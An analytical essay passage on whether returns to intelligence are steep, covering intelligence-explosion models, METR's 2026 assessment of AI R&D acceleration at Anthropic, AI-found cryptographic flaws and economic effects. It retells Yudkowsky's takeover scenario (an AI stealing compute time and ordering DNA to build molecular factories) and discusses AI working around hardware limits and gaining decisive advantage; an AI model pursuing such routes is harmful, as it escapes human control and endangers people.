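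Simonton had predicted such a peak in 1985. He assumed that people can follow a leader who is up to one standard deviation cleverer than they are, and that anyone cleverer than the leader is a potential critic. If the leader is z standard deviations above the group's average, and Φ(z) is the share of the group that is less intelligent than the leader, the leader's influence is

[Φ(z) − Φ(z − 1)] − [1 − Φ(z)].

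The first bracket is the share of people who are less intelligent than the leader but can still follow, and the second is the share of potential critics. A leader 1.2 standard deviations above the group's average can reach 31% of the group and has 12% as potential critics, a balance of 19 percentage points. At two standard deviations there are hardly any critics, but only 14% can follow, so the balance falls to 11 points. The balance peaks at z = 0.5 + ln 2, or about 1.2, which is 18 IQ points above the group's average. For offices with an average IQ of 106, the peak is an IQ of 124, close to the 120 that Antonakis and his colleagues observed.

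The evidence for the downward part of the curve is thin. If the managers' scores followed a bell curve, only about ten of the 171 scored above 130. Antonakis and his colleagues also stress that the ratings measure how leaders seem to others, and they think intelligence matters greatly for how well leaders perform. They cite a correlation of 0.55 between the estimated intelligence of American presidents and historians' ratings of their performance. No president took an IQ test for this research, so admiration for a president may have raised both the estimates and the ratings. The psychologist Cecil Gibb wrote in 1969 that "the crowd prefers to be ill-governed by people it can understand", and the presidents with the highest estimated intelligence won by the narrowest margins.

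This limit applies to power gained through popularity, and it may not hold for AI. Simonton assumes in his model that leaders do not simplify what they say, because doing so would make them sound condescending to some listeners and unsophisticated to others. A language model can give each listener a different explanation in private. It can also advise a popular human leader, who only needs to understand the advice.

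### Chollet's argument and Aaronson's reply

In 2017 François Chollet, an AI researcher then at Google, published an essay against the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that the usefulness of intelligence has limits, because people of extraordinary intelligence don't achieve correspondingly extraordinary results. This is plausible. About one person in 2,300 has an IQ above 150, or about 3.5 million people worldwide if the bell curve holds that far out, and very few of them run anything large. He also argued that most intelligence lies in culture rather than in individuals, much as Henrich does.

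The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *Quickies*, a blog post from that December, answered by naming von Neumann, Newton and Einstein. They are good counterexamples if "extraordinary results" means discoveries, but weaker ones if it means power, since none of the three ruled anyone. Einstein turned down the largely ceremonial presidency of Israel in 1952. His refusal points to a gap in Chollet's argument. Most brilliant people don't spend their lives trying to dominate others, so their lack of power may reflect their goals more than their abilities.

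Aaronson also objected to Chollet's use of the "no free lunch" theorem, which says that no search method beats blind guessing on average over all possible problems. With a combination lock set at random, for example, even the cleverest burglar can do no better than try one number after another. But most problems that people care about have structure, and the theorem puts no useful limit on what intelligence can do with those. Someone who knows that a telephone directory is in alphabetical order can find a name among a million entries by looking in only about twenty places, halving the remaining entries each time.

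Aaronson found some valuable criticisms in Chollet's essay, but nothing close to a proof that an intelligence explosion is impossible. He thought Chollet's certainty was as unwarranted as the futurist Ray Kurzweil's on the other side. Aaronson seems right. Brilliant people seldom become powerful, which is good evidence against the idea that a slightly better mind automatically takes control. It is much weaker evidence about a mind that is far better than any of theirs, or one that works single-mindedly for power.

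### Nations and teams

Intelligence may matter more in groups than in individuals. In *Hive Mind* (2015), the economist Garett Jones argues that a nation's average test score predicts its prosperity far better than a person's score predicts that person's pay. By his estimates, one extra IQ point goes with about 1% higher wages for an individual, while one extra point in a country's average goes with about 6% higher output per person, which compounds to almost 80% over ten points.

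Jones's explanation is that people benefit from the intelligence of those around them. He argues that higher-scoring groups save more, cooperate more easily, choose better policies and make fewer mistakes in joint work. Fewer mistakes matter when a single one can ruin a whole project. Suppose ten workers each do one step of such a project. If each is right 90% of the time, the project succeeds 35% of the time (0.9¹⁰). Replacing one worker with someone who is right 95% of the time raises the success rate only to 37%, while replacing all ten raises it to 60%. So an employer would pay little extra for one better worker, even though a country full of them would be much richer.

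The sixfold difference is probably too large. Wealth pays for schools, food and medicine that raise test scores, so some of the causation runs from prosperity to intelligence. Many countries' averages also come from small or unrepresentative samples. Averaging also removes individual luck, so national scores would look like better predictors than individual scores even if nobody benefited from clever neighbours. But the arithmetic of the ten-step project does not depend on these data.

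A company that improves an AI model can replace every copy at once, which raises reliability at every step of a project that the copies carry out. If the project has a hundred steps, going from 90% to 95% reliability per step multiplies the chance of success by more than 200, although that chance is still only 0.6%. The effect shrinks as the workers approach perfection. On a ten-step project, going from 99% to 99.9% raises the success rate only from 90% to 99%. Copies also tend to share blind spots, so a copy that checks another's work may miss a mistake it would have made itself. A human team with varied backgrounds has some protection against this.

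### What people can't show about AI

All these studies compare people who think at similar speeds, live about equally long and can't be copied. A forty-year career at 2,000 hours a year is 80,000 hours of work, and even the most brilliant person can't do much more than that. Ten thousand copies of an AI would do 80,000 hours of work in one eight-hour day, if the work can be divided. Such an AI could be much more powerful than a person of equal intelligence, but its advantage would come from the number of copies. A company with a less intelligent model and more chips would have the same advantage, so this isn't evidence that returns to intelligence itself are steep.

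The claim of steep returns is weak when applied to one slightly cleverer person among many similar people. Greater intelligence brings benefits all the way to the top of the scale, but they are mostly proportionate. Nobody knows whether this pattern continues for a mind well beyond the human range, because there are no data there. That makes extrapolation equally unsafe for people who expect AI to gain little power and for people who expect returns to rise sharply.

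Clever people also face social limits that might not apply to an AI. Anyone who wants great power needs help from others, who have their own plans. Napoleon couldn't command on two battlefields at once, so he had to rely on his marshals, several of whom eventually turned against him. An AI could delegate to copies of itself, which would be an advantage as long as the copies continued to share its goals.

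## AI systems used to improve AI

An AI that can delegate to copies of itself can also assign them to AI research. Clever bankers and chemists use their ability to make money or discoveries, which doesn't make them any cleverer, but an AI doing AI research can use its ability to produce a better researcher. Even modest returns to intelligence could then compound, so the claim that returns are steep matters more in AI research than anywhere else.

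The philosopher David Chalmers called the condition for this a "proportionality thesis", which Yudkowsky quotes in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. The thesis is that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. Suppose people build an AI 10% more capable than they are, it builds one 10% more capable than itself, and so on. The 49th AI is more than a hundred times as capable as the people who built the first. But if each gain is only four fifths of the one before (10%, 8%, 6.4% and so on), capability levels off at 63% above the human level.

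### The multiplication factor k

Yudkowsky compared AI self-improvement to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, a neutron can split an atom and release more neutrons, which can split more atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of new neutrons each neutron produces. If k is 0.9, a hundred neutrons lead to ninety, then eighty-one, and the reaction dies out after about a thousand in all. If k is above one, the number grows exponentially. For AI, k is the amount of further improvement that one unit of improvement makes possible.

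The speed of a chain reaction also depends on how long each round takes. In the pile that Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. About 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, and without them k would have been only 0.9946, so the reaction could grow only as fast as the late ones appeared. If prompt neutrons alone had brought k to 1.0006, the number of neutrons would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. An AI that needs a new chip factory before its next improvement is like Fermi's pile. One that can rewrite its own software overnight is more like a bomb, in which k is about 2.3 and the reaction doesn't depend on late neutrons.

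One of Yudkowsky's three scenarios is an "intelligence fizzle", in which k is below one. The argument for it comes from computer science, where most interesting tasks require exponentially more computing power for each steady gain in performance, because there are vast numbers of possibilities to search and the easiest improvements are found first. An AI that puts w units of work into improving itself would then gain only log(w) units. If w is a million, the gain is 6 (in base 10). Reinvesting those 6 units raises the gain to log(1,000,006), or about 6.0000026, and further rounds add practically nothing. In this scenario, engineers can build an artificial John von Neumann, but it achieves less than the original because the easy discoveries have already been made, and a million copies achieve only logarithmically more than one. Skilled people remain cheaper than AI, and life goes on much as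 before.

If k is slightly above one, the result is an "intelligence combustion". The world economy has grown roughly exponentially for decades, as one would expect if clever agents reinvest their gains at a k of about one. Replacing brains with silicon need not change this. The first AIs do a small part of the world's mental work, and their share rises as they get cheaper, so growth speeds up gradually.

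An "intelligence explosion" requires quick improvements alone to produce a k far above one. Yudkowsky argues that people have never been able to use the gains from farming, science or computers to make their brains bigger or faster, and that an AI could do this for itself. He also relied on the steady pace of human evolution. In his scenario, an AI rewrites its software, buys or steals time on other people's computers, and becomes able to predict how proteins fold. It emails DNA sequences to laboratories that make proteins to order, some within 72 hours, and uses the proteins to build molecular factories and then much faster processors. DeepMind's AlphaFold, a specialised program designed by people, largely solved protein structure prediction in 2020, before any AI had improved itself in the way he describes.

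The logarithm argument is weaker than it looks because it measures effort and gain in the same unit. In chess, strength in rating points rises with the logarithm of computing power, but for self-improvement, the gain that matters is how much more research the improved AI can do. If each extra point of ability made the AI ten times as productive at research, logarithmic returns in ability would become proportional returns in research, and k could be one or more.

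Yudkowsky did not claim to know the value of k. Fermi understood neutrons well enough to calculate that his pile would go critical between the 56th and 57th layers of bricks, but nobody understands thinking well enough to make a similar calculation. Uranium also doesn't push the control rod back out, whereas a capable AI that runs short of hardware may look for a way around the shortage, which makes forecasting harder.

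### Bostrom's equation and Benthall's critique

Bostrom's model, published a year later, separates the effort from the difficulty:

dI/dt = O ÷ R.

Here I is intelligence, O is optimization power (the effort that goes into improving the system), and R is recalcitrance (the system's resistance to being improved). Bostrom expected O to rise as the system became able to improve itself. If R stays the same, intelligence then grows exponentially.

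Benthall's *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2017) considers what happens if recalcitrance rises too, as it would if a system found the easy improvements first. Suppose outside researchers contribute one unit of effort a year and the system contributes as many units as it has intelligence. Intelligence starts at 1, so total effort starts at 2, and recalcitrance also starts at 2. If recalcitrance stays at 2, intelligence reaches about 296 after ten years. If recalcitrance instead rises by one for every unit of intelligence gained, it exactly cancels the extra effort, so intelligence grows by one unit a year and reaches 11 after ten years.

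Benthall concluded that linear growth in intelligence would not be an explosion. That follows only if intelligence has a meaningful unit, and Benthall noted that Bostrom had not provided one. As with the scores for the village idiot and Einstein, the result depends on the scale, because growth that is linear on one scale can be exponential on another. The critique does show that self-improvement alone isn't enough for an explosion, because the outcome also depends on how quickly the work gets harder.

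To estimate how far an AI can improve by rewriting itself, Benthall looked at prediction, a skill that hacking, persuasion and most other routes to power require. An AI that predicts by updating its beliefs on evidence can improve in four ways. It can calculate more accurately, until its calculations are perfect, or faster, up to the limit of its hardware. It can start from better assumptions, but it needs evidence to know which ones are better. It can also get more data, which it has to collect from the outside world. Benthall concluded that an AI can't improve very far by rewriting itself, and that policy should concentrate on who can collect and store data.

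These limits almost certainly exist, but Benthall did not estimate how far present systems are from them. Programmers have been making AI methods faster and more accurate for decades and are still finding improvements. Some subjects also need no outside data. AlphaZero learned chess from the rules alone, and a mathematical proof requires calculation, not observation. Benthall's argument is stronger for medicine or politics, where an AI has to wait for patients' outcomes or election results.

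### A model with measurable parameters

Forecasters now usually adapt a model that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain how research drives economic growth. Let A be the level of AI software, meaning how much a system can do with a fixed amount of computing power. If A doubles, the same chips do the work of twice as many. Let E be the research effort. The growth rate of A is then proportional to

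E^λ × A^(−β).

The exponent λ measures how strongly progress responds to extra effort. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles progress. It is lower if researchers get in one another's way or make the same discovery twice. With a λ of 0.7, for example, doubling the effort raises progress by only 62%. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas become harder to find. With a β of 0.8, every doubling of A makes the next percentage gain 1.74 times as hard (2^0.8), so a laboratory has to keep adding staff and chips to maintain its pace.

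Once AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort (E) rises in proportion to the level of software (A), so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β). If λ is larger than β, each doubling of A takes less time than the last, because the added research effort more than offsets the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. If the two are equal, A doubles at regular intervals. If β is larger, each doubling takes longer than the last.

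Suppose that λ is 1 and the first doubling takes 12 months. If β is 0.8, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the one before (2^(−0.2)), so infinitely many doublings would take only about 93 months in total (12 ÷ (1 − 2^(−0.2))). If β is 1.25, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the one before (2^0.25), and the total time grows without limit.

| Rise in software level | β = 0.8 | β = 1 | β = 1.25 |
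|---|---|---|---|
| 32 times | 46 months | 60 months | 87 months |
| 1,024 times | 70 months | 120 months | 295 months |
| about a million times | 87 months | 240 months | 1,966 months |

A millionfold improvement takes about seven years in one case and 164 in the other, though the values of β differ by less than 0.5. Scott Alexander's example of an AI that cuts its waiting time by a tenth with every breakthrough has the same form. Alexander assumed the size of that cut, but here it depends on quantities that people can try to measure.

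Even the accelerating case starts slowly. With a β of 0.8, the time per doubling takes almost four years to fall from twelve months to six. A takeoff in weeks comes only near the end. Once a doubling takes a month, all the remaining doublings, though infinite in number, would take less than eight months in total. In practice the doublings must stop at some point, because no program can do an infinite amount with a finite computer. The model also assumes that each improvement comes into use at once, whereas training a large model takes weeks or months. Unless AI also shortens the training, this sets a minimum time per doubling.

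Progress accelerates if λ ÷ β is more than one, and the estimates fall on both sides of that. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, put the ratio at about 0.8 for the chess engine Stockfish and about 1.4 for computer vision in *Do the returns to software R&D point towards a singularity?* (2024), with wide margins of error. In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden (2025), of the research group Forethought, used a range from 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2. If λ is 1, a ratio of 0.4 means that each doubling takes 2.8 times as long as the last, and a ratio of 3.6 means that it takes 0.6 times as long. They gave a software intelligence explosion about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance of fitting in more than ten. Both estimates depend on judgments about how much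 research went into each improvement, and neither rules out a fizzle or an explosion.

### Whether experiments are the bottleneck

All this assumes that thinking is what limits research. AI researchers also run experiments, which need chips, and thinking faster does not give an AI more chips. Suppose a project spends half its time on thinking and coding and half on waiting for results. If AI does the thinking and coding ten times as fast, the project goes 1.8 times as fast (1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.05)). Even if AI does them instantly, the project goes only twice as fast.

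A milder bottleneck could also prevent acceleration. If research effort depends equally on thinking and computing power, then with a fixed stock of chips, effort rises with the square root of A. With a λ of 1 and a β of 0.8, the exponent on A falls from +0.2, which gave an explosion, to −0.3 (0.5 − 0.8), and each doubling takes 1.23 times as long as the last.

People who expect an intelligence explosion argue that better researchers choose better experiments, stop the hopeless ones early and learn more from small ones. They also argue that better software reduces the computing each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more of them. Critics reply that some ideas work in small models but fail in large ones, so researchers have to test them at close to full size, and the full size keeps growing.

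*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) uses data on staff and computing power at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek to estimate whether researchers can substitute for computing power. They seemed able to when computing power was measured in the ordinary way. But when it was measured by how many experiments a company could run at the size of its best models, researchers and computing power seemed to be complements, each of little use without the other. The dispute is therefore largely about how big an experiment has to be to be informative. Outsiders can't easily find this out, because the companies that know have commercial reasons not to publish it.

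### What METR found at Anthropic

Until recently there was little direct evidence about AI's effect on AI research. In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held an expert workshop on the subject. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes two opposing views. Some observers thought full automation was coming and might bring rapid acceleration, while others saw AI as an ordinary extension of the software tools researchers already used.

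The most detailed evidence since then is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Staff from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that tests advanced models, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use. They judged that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

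The main public support for this is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025 the score has risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores might have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models.

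Unreleased models made a difference to the result. As the commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out, someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could see one jump, with the model Mythos, and otherwise an unchanged pace. The scores of internal models are hard to reconcile with a single jump. (RSI in the title stands for recursive self-improvement.)

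A faster pace doesn't by itself show that AI caused it. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered more in late 2025. If Anthropic has gone from one unit of progress a year to two, and AI is responsible for 80% of the extra unit, then AI alone would have raised the pace to 1.8. The project that spent half its time waiting for experiments also reached 1.8 when AI did the rest of the work ten times as fast, and it could never have passed 2, however fast the AI became. If Anthropic's research were limited in the same way, AI could speed it up only slightly more. But METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration in the next year.

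Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and METR disclosed that the company had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to Mowshowitz, this included the analysis of bottlenecks. METR also wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. The conclusion may still be right, but outside readers can't check the part that matters most for an intelligence explosion.

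Anthropic's own figures are similar. In August 2026 it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low but considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought that they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

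Well-informed people had expected a smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who had argued in 2025 that progress was not slowing, expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to Mowshowitz. Mowshowitz also quotes an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd, in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and may have almost fully automated it by the end of that year. Todd's extrapolation extends a short trend a long way, and the last tasks to automate may be the hardest.

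A twofold speed-up is large, but it isn't yet an explosion. When AI takes over work from people, research gets faster even if λ is well below β. This gain happens once, as AI's share of the work rises towards 100%. After that, whether the pace keeps increasing depends on λ − β. On a graph of capability, a one-time gain looks like a bend followed by a steeper straight line, while a self-sustaining gain keeps curving upwards. It is too early to tell the two apart, because there is only about a year of data since the bend and the confidence interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8.

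### Google DeepMind and Epoch AI

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" in the company's own work, though AI is automating some components of the research with people still involved. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of DeepMind's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Decrypt also reports that the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which Google attributed to more computing power and more investment in the organisation.

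This is good evidence that automating a task can speed up the whole process by much less than it speeds up the task. If coding takes a fifth of a project's time and AI makes it instantaneous, the project gets only 25% faster (1 ÷ 0.8), and checking the code uses up some of the time saved.

Seven weeks after Argon's release, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded less cautious. In an interview the *Financial Times* published on 29 November, he called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the quality of the recent models and the speed of their release (Faisal, 2026, *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself*). AI was helping to design architectures, tune settings, generate training data and find faults in its successors. He did not say that the process ran on its own, and he promised that people would continue to oversee it.

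Both statements may be true. Google's finding was about the period before Argon, while Kavukcuoglu was also talking about Carbon, Hydrogen and Neon, which followed it within five weeks. But those four models differ mainly in how they trade speed against depth, and a company can release variants quickly without making faster progress at the frontier. Each statement also suited its audience, since a safety report can reassure regulators and an interview can impress customers. The October finding deserves more weight because Google based it on measurements, and Kavukcuoglu gave no comparable figure in the interview.

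Public measurements show rapid progress but not its cause. The best score on Epoch AI's index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174 in November 2026, five points above the previous record, according to *The Epoch Brief* for that month. Five points is about four months' progress at the earlier rate. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues tested public models for METR on skills that matter in AI research and warned that these skills were also getting harder to measure.

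Epoch AI's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026) shows that models with similar benchmark scores can differ widely in useful work. Epoch gave six recent models tasks from its own work and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of its employees. No model met that standard on any task, though two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, but the two were roughly level on Epoch's index, which combines benchmarks into a single score.

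In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people. This poor judgement matters for self-improvement because a system that tries a thousand changes has to keep the good ones. It does little harm when a benchmark or proof checker can select the changes, but a system that has to judge its own work may keep changes that only look like improvements, so a person still has to check them.

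Epoch's staff write analyses and don't train frontier models, so the test is an imperfect guide to work inside Anthropic or Google. But its result fits METR's finding, which was about well-specified tasks. A laboratory could do such tasks twice as fast and still rely on people to decide what is worth doing. In the model's terms, research effort at that laboratory would not yet rise in proportion to A.

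### Whether one project could keep the gains

Even rapid self-improvement gives one project a decisive strategic advantage only if the improvements stay within that project. Robin Hanson has long argued that they would not, because innovation consists mostly of many small advances spread across many organisations, which buy from and imitate one another and hire one another's people. He argues that each team contributes little compared with what it takes from others, even when some of the workers are AIs. Yudkowsky associated roughly this view with the case where k is just above one, though he noted that Hanson had not confirmed that the description was fair.

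Hanson predicted that the world economy would come to double in a month to a year, compared with about 23 years at a growth rate of 3%. But he rejects the idea that one project would grow this fast while the rest of the world stood still.

Copying can limit how far one laboratory gets ahead. In a simple example, five laboratories each make 20 improvements a year, and each copies the others' improvements a year after they appear. One laboratory then uses AI to double its output to 40. After a year it is 20 improvements ahead, and its lead stays at 20 because its rivals now copy its extra improvements as fast as it makes new ones. All five then advance by 120 improvements a year, so the leader is two months ahead. Without copying, its lead would grow by another 20 improvements every year.

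The result changes if the leader's progress compounds faster than rivals can copy it. With a six-month delay, the leader is 1.4 times as capable as its followers if its software doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Hanson's objection is therefore strong against a k just above one, but much weaker against the explosion Yudkowsky described, in which an AI goes through many rounds of improvement before anyone outside has understood the first.

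The evidence of 2026 mostly favors Hanson so far. Anthropic had been improving its models at about twice its old pace for a year, yet in November Epoch found OpenAI's best public model roughly level with Anthropic's on Epoch's index. OpenAI had either sped up as well or kept up by other means. The comparison leaves out unreleased models, so a private lead could be larger. Anthropic evidently believes its methods are worth hiding, since it told METR that the redactions were meant to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". Secrecy can delay rivals in catching up, but Anthropic would need it only if rivals could use those methods.

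## What stronger models have changed in security, laboratories and the economy

If returns to intelligence are steep, better models should bring large gains in work unrelated to building AI. Models have improved so much since 2024, especially in mathematics, that this can now be checked.

### What else results depend on

In *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay of October 2024, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, applied the economic idea of marginal returns to intelligence. The marginal return on an input is the extra result from one more unit of it. An air force that has run out of planes, for instance, gains little by hiring more pilots. Amodei proposed asking how much being smarter helps with a task, and how soon. Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, later opened a conference paper with that question.

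Amodei imagined an AI that is smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and runs as millions of copies, each thinking 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. Even this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would run into five obstacles:

- The outside world moves at its own speed. Cells take days to grow, and many experiments can't start until an earlier one has finished.
- The data may not exist. Particle physicists have many theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them.
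- Some systems are too complex or chaotic for anyone to predict far ahead.
- Laws, habits and governments slow things down. Amodei thinks that regulation or misplaced fears have held back nuclear power and supersonic flight, though both work.
- Physical laws set absolute limits, for example on how little energy a computation can use.

He expected intelligence to find ways around most of these in time, perhaps by inventing a laboratory method that replaces experiments on animals.

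Amodei guessed that AI would speed up progress in biology about tenfold. He argued that roughly one major discovery a year, often a new technique, drives more than half of the field's progress, and that cleverer researchers would make such discoveries faster. Biologists had known since the 1980s about the bacterial immune system behind the gene-editing tool CRISPR, but took another 25 years to see what it could do. The delay is good evidence that ideas were scarcer than experiments. He also noted that the same few people often make several of these discoveries. This is weaker evidence, because early success brings money and good colleagues, as it may have done for Shockley's scientists.

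Amodei doubted that AI could fit a century of biology into one year. If a treatment needs ten successive rounds of experiments lasting two months each, it will take at least twenty months unless more thought makes some of the rounds unnecessary. But a thousand treatments can be tested in parallel, so a large population of AIs might deliver very little for twenty months and then many treatments at once.

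Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, April 2025) that the effects of AI depend on power, or "the ability to modify one's environment", and that intelligence is the wrong thing to measure. Technology has multiplied human power many times over, and they think AI continues that pattern. They see no useful sense in which AI is more intelligent than people who use AI. They also expected economic transformation to take decades, because inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to adopt them each takes time.

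The blogger oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that the comparison between AI and people with AI is "true by construction", since any improvement in the AI also counts as an improvement in the team. In chess, people have added nothing to the best engines' play since about 2013, though Garry Kasparov long maintained that a person and an engine together could beat the best engine alone. The objection is right about ability, but it doesn't settle who has the power. Someone who can't improve any of Stockfish's moves can still decide whom it plays and when to turn it off.

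Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call AI transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but think that human and organisational change will determine how fast its effects arrive. They link to Amodei's essay as an example of the belief that superintelligence will remove every bottleneck. This is unfair to Amodei, who spends several pages on the bottlenecks. He and his critics agree that results depend on more than intelligence, but disagree about how quickly the other obstacles will be overcome.

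### Codebreaking

The clearest case of a large gain comes from cryptography. In July 2026 Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found a way to halve the effective key strength of HAWK, a digital signature scheme. Such schemes let a computer verify the source of a message or website. HAWK was a candidate for a US standard meant to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. The attack took 60 hours to find and cost about $100,000 (Constantin 2026, *Claude found mathematical flaws in two cryptographic algorithms*). HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day.

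Cryptographers usually measure a scheme's strength in bits, and each bit doubles an attacker's work, so losing half the bits cuts the work by far more than half. If a scheme drops from 128 bits to 64, breaking it takes about 18 billion billion (2⁶⁴) times fewer steps.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) also describes a result on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The model improved on earlier attacks against a weakened version that scrambles the data fewer times than the real one. Constantin puts the improvement at a factor of 200 to 800, or about eight to ten bits, for roughly the same cost. The same model achieved far less against AES than against HAWK, probably because cryptographers had studied AES for more than twenty-five years, leaving less to find. Companies also tend to publish their successes, so neither result shows how often such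 searches fail.

Neither attack affects any system in use. The HAWK result was valuable because it saved people from adopting a weak standard, but it gave Anthropic no power over anyone. It might have if banks and governments had already relied on HAWK and the company had kept the attack secret. Mythos was still unreleased at the time (Green, 2026, *Some thoughts about Anthropic's new cryptanalysis results*), so few outsiders could have made the same search.

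### Finding flaws and fixing them

Flaws in the mathematics of an encryption code are rare, but programmers often make mistakes in ordinary software. Anthropic reports that Mythos could find and exploit vulnerabilities in almost every program its staff tested it on.

*Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*, an article on the technology site Clubic, reported that public records listed more than 100,000 new software flaws for the year by mid-November 2026, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the surge. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number of exploited flaws rose from fewer than 700 to about 1,400. If attackers had been too busy to use more flaws, the number would have stayed below 700 and the share would have fallen by half. They evidently had the capacity to use more, perhaps because they have AI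 too. These exploitation figures are uncertain, since attackers hide their work and may not exploit some of this year's flaws until next year.

Defenders with enough staff can also turn discoveries into fixes. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Elsewhere, fixes lag far behind discoveries. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* covered a critical review by VulnCheck of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4% of the total had a recorded fix.

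A maintainer has to confirm that a reported flaw is real, change the code without breaking anything else and release a new version, which users then have to install. Much of the world's software depends on a few volunteers. Suppose they receive 15 reports a week and can fix 20. If AI quadruples the number of reports to 60, the volunteers fix only a third more flaws than before, and the backlog grows by 40 a week. Users may then be less safe than before, because attackers with similar tools can find the flaws that are still waiting to be fixed.

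### Novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong and colleagues, February 2026) tested whether AI helps beginners with practical laboratory work. The study randomly assigned 153 novices to a group that could use AI models or a group that had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core set of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it.

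A result like this can't exclude a large benefit, because so few people in either group succeeded. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference d between two success rates, each group needs about

n = 16 × p × (1 − p) ÷ d²

people, where p is the average of the two rates. If AI doubled the success rate from 6% to 12%, each group would need about 360 people (16 × 0.09 × 0.91 ÷ 0.06²), nearly five times as many as the trial had. When Hong and colleagues pooled the separate tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62 times. So AI may have helped somewhat, though it clearly did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers.

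The models also date from mid-2025, when the best ones were just reaching olympiad gold. Newer ones may give better help, especially if they can watch through a camera and correct mistakes as they happen. The trial also provides little evidence about Amodei's forecast, which concerned an AI that directs skilled people and chooses their experiments. Beginners lack those people's manual skill, even with good instructions.

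Returns have been much steeper in a part of biology that can be done on a computer. Scientists' methods for predicting protein structures had stalled at about 40% accuracy, as oliviahelens notes, before DeepMind's AlphaFold reached about 90%. AlphaFold learned from some 170,000 structures that experimenters had worked out over half a century, so the slow physical work was already done and the remaining problem was computational.

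### The effect on GDP

In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, the economist Jason Furman estimated in November 2026 that building data centres had so far raised US GDP by about 0.3%. That is less than two months' growth for an economy growing by 2% a year. The buildout is set to be one of the largest peacetime investment booms in American history, but most of the money goes on imports, which add to other countries' output. Including the extra spending that came with the stock market boom raises the estimated gain to about 0.6%.

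This figure measures what companies spend on AI, and building a data centre adds the same amount to GDP however well its models work. Productivity, or output per hour of work, is a better measure of what the models achieve. Furman calls the signs of a productivity gain "debatable and not large".

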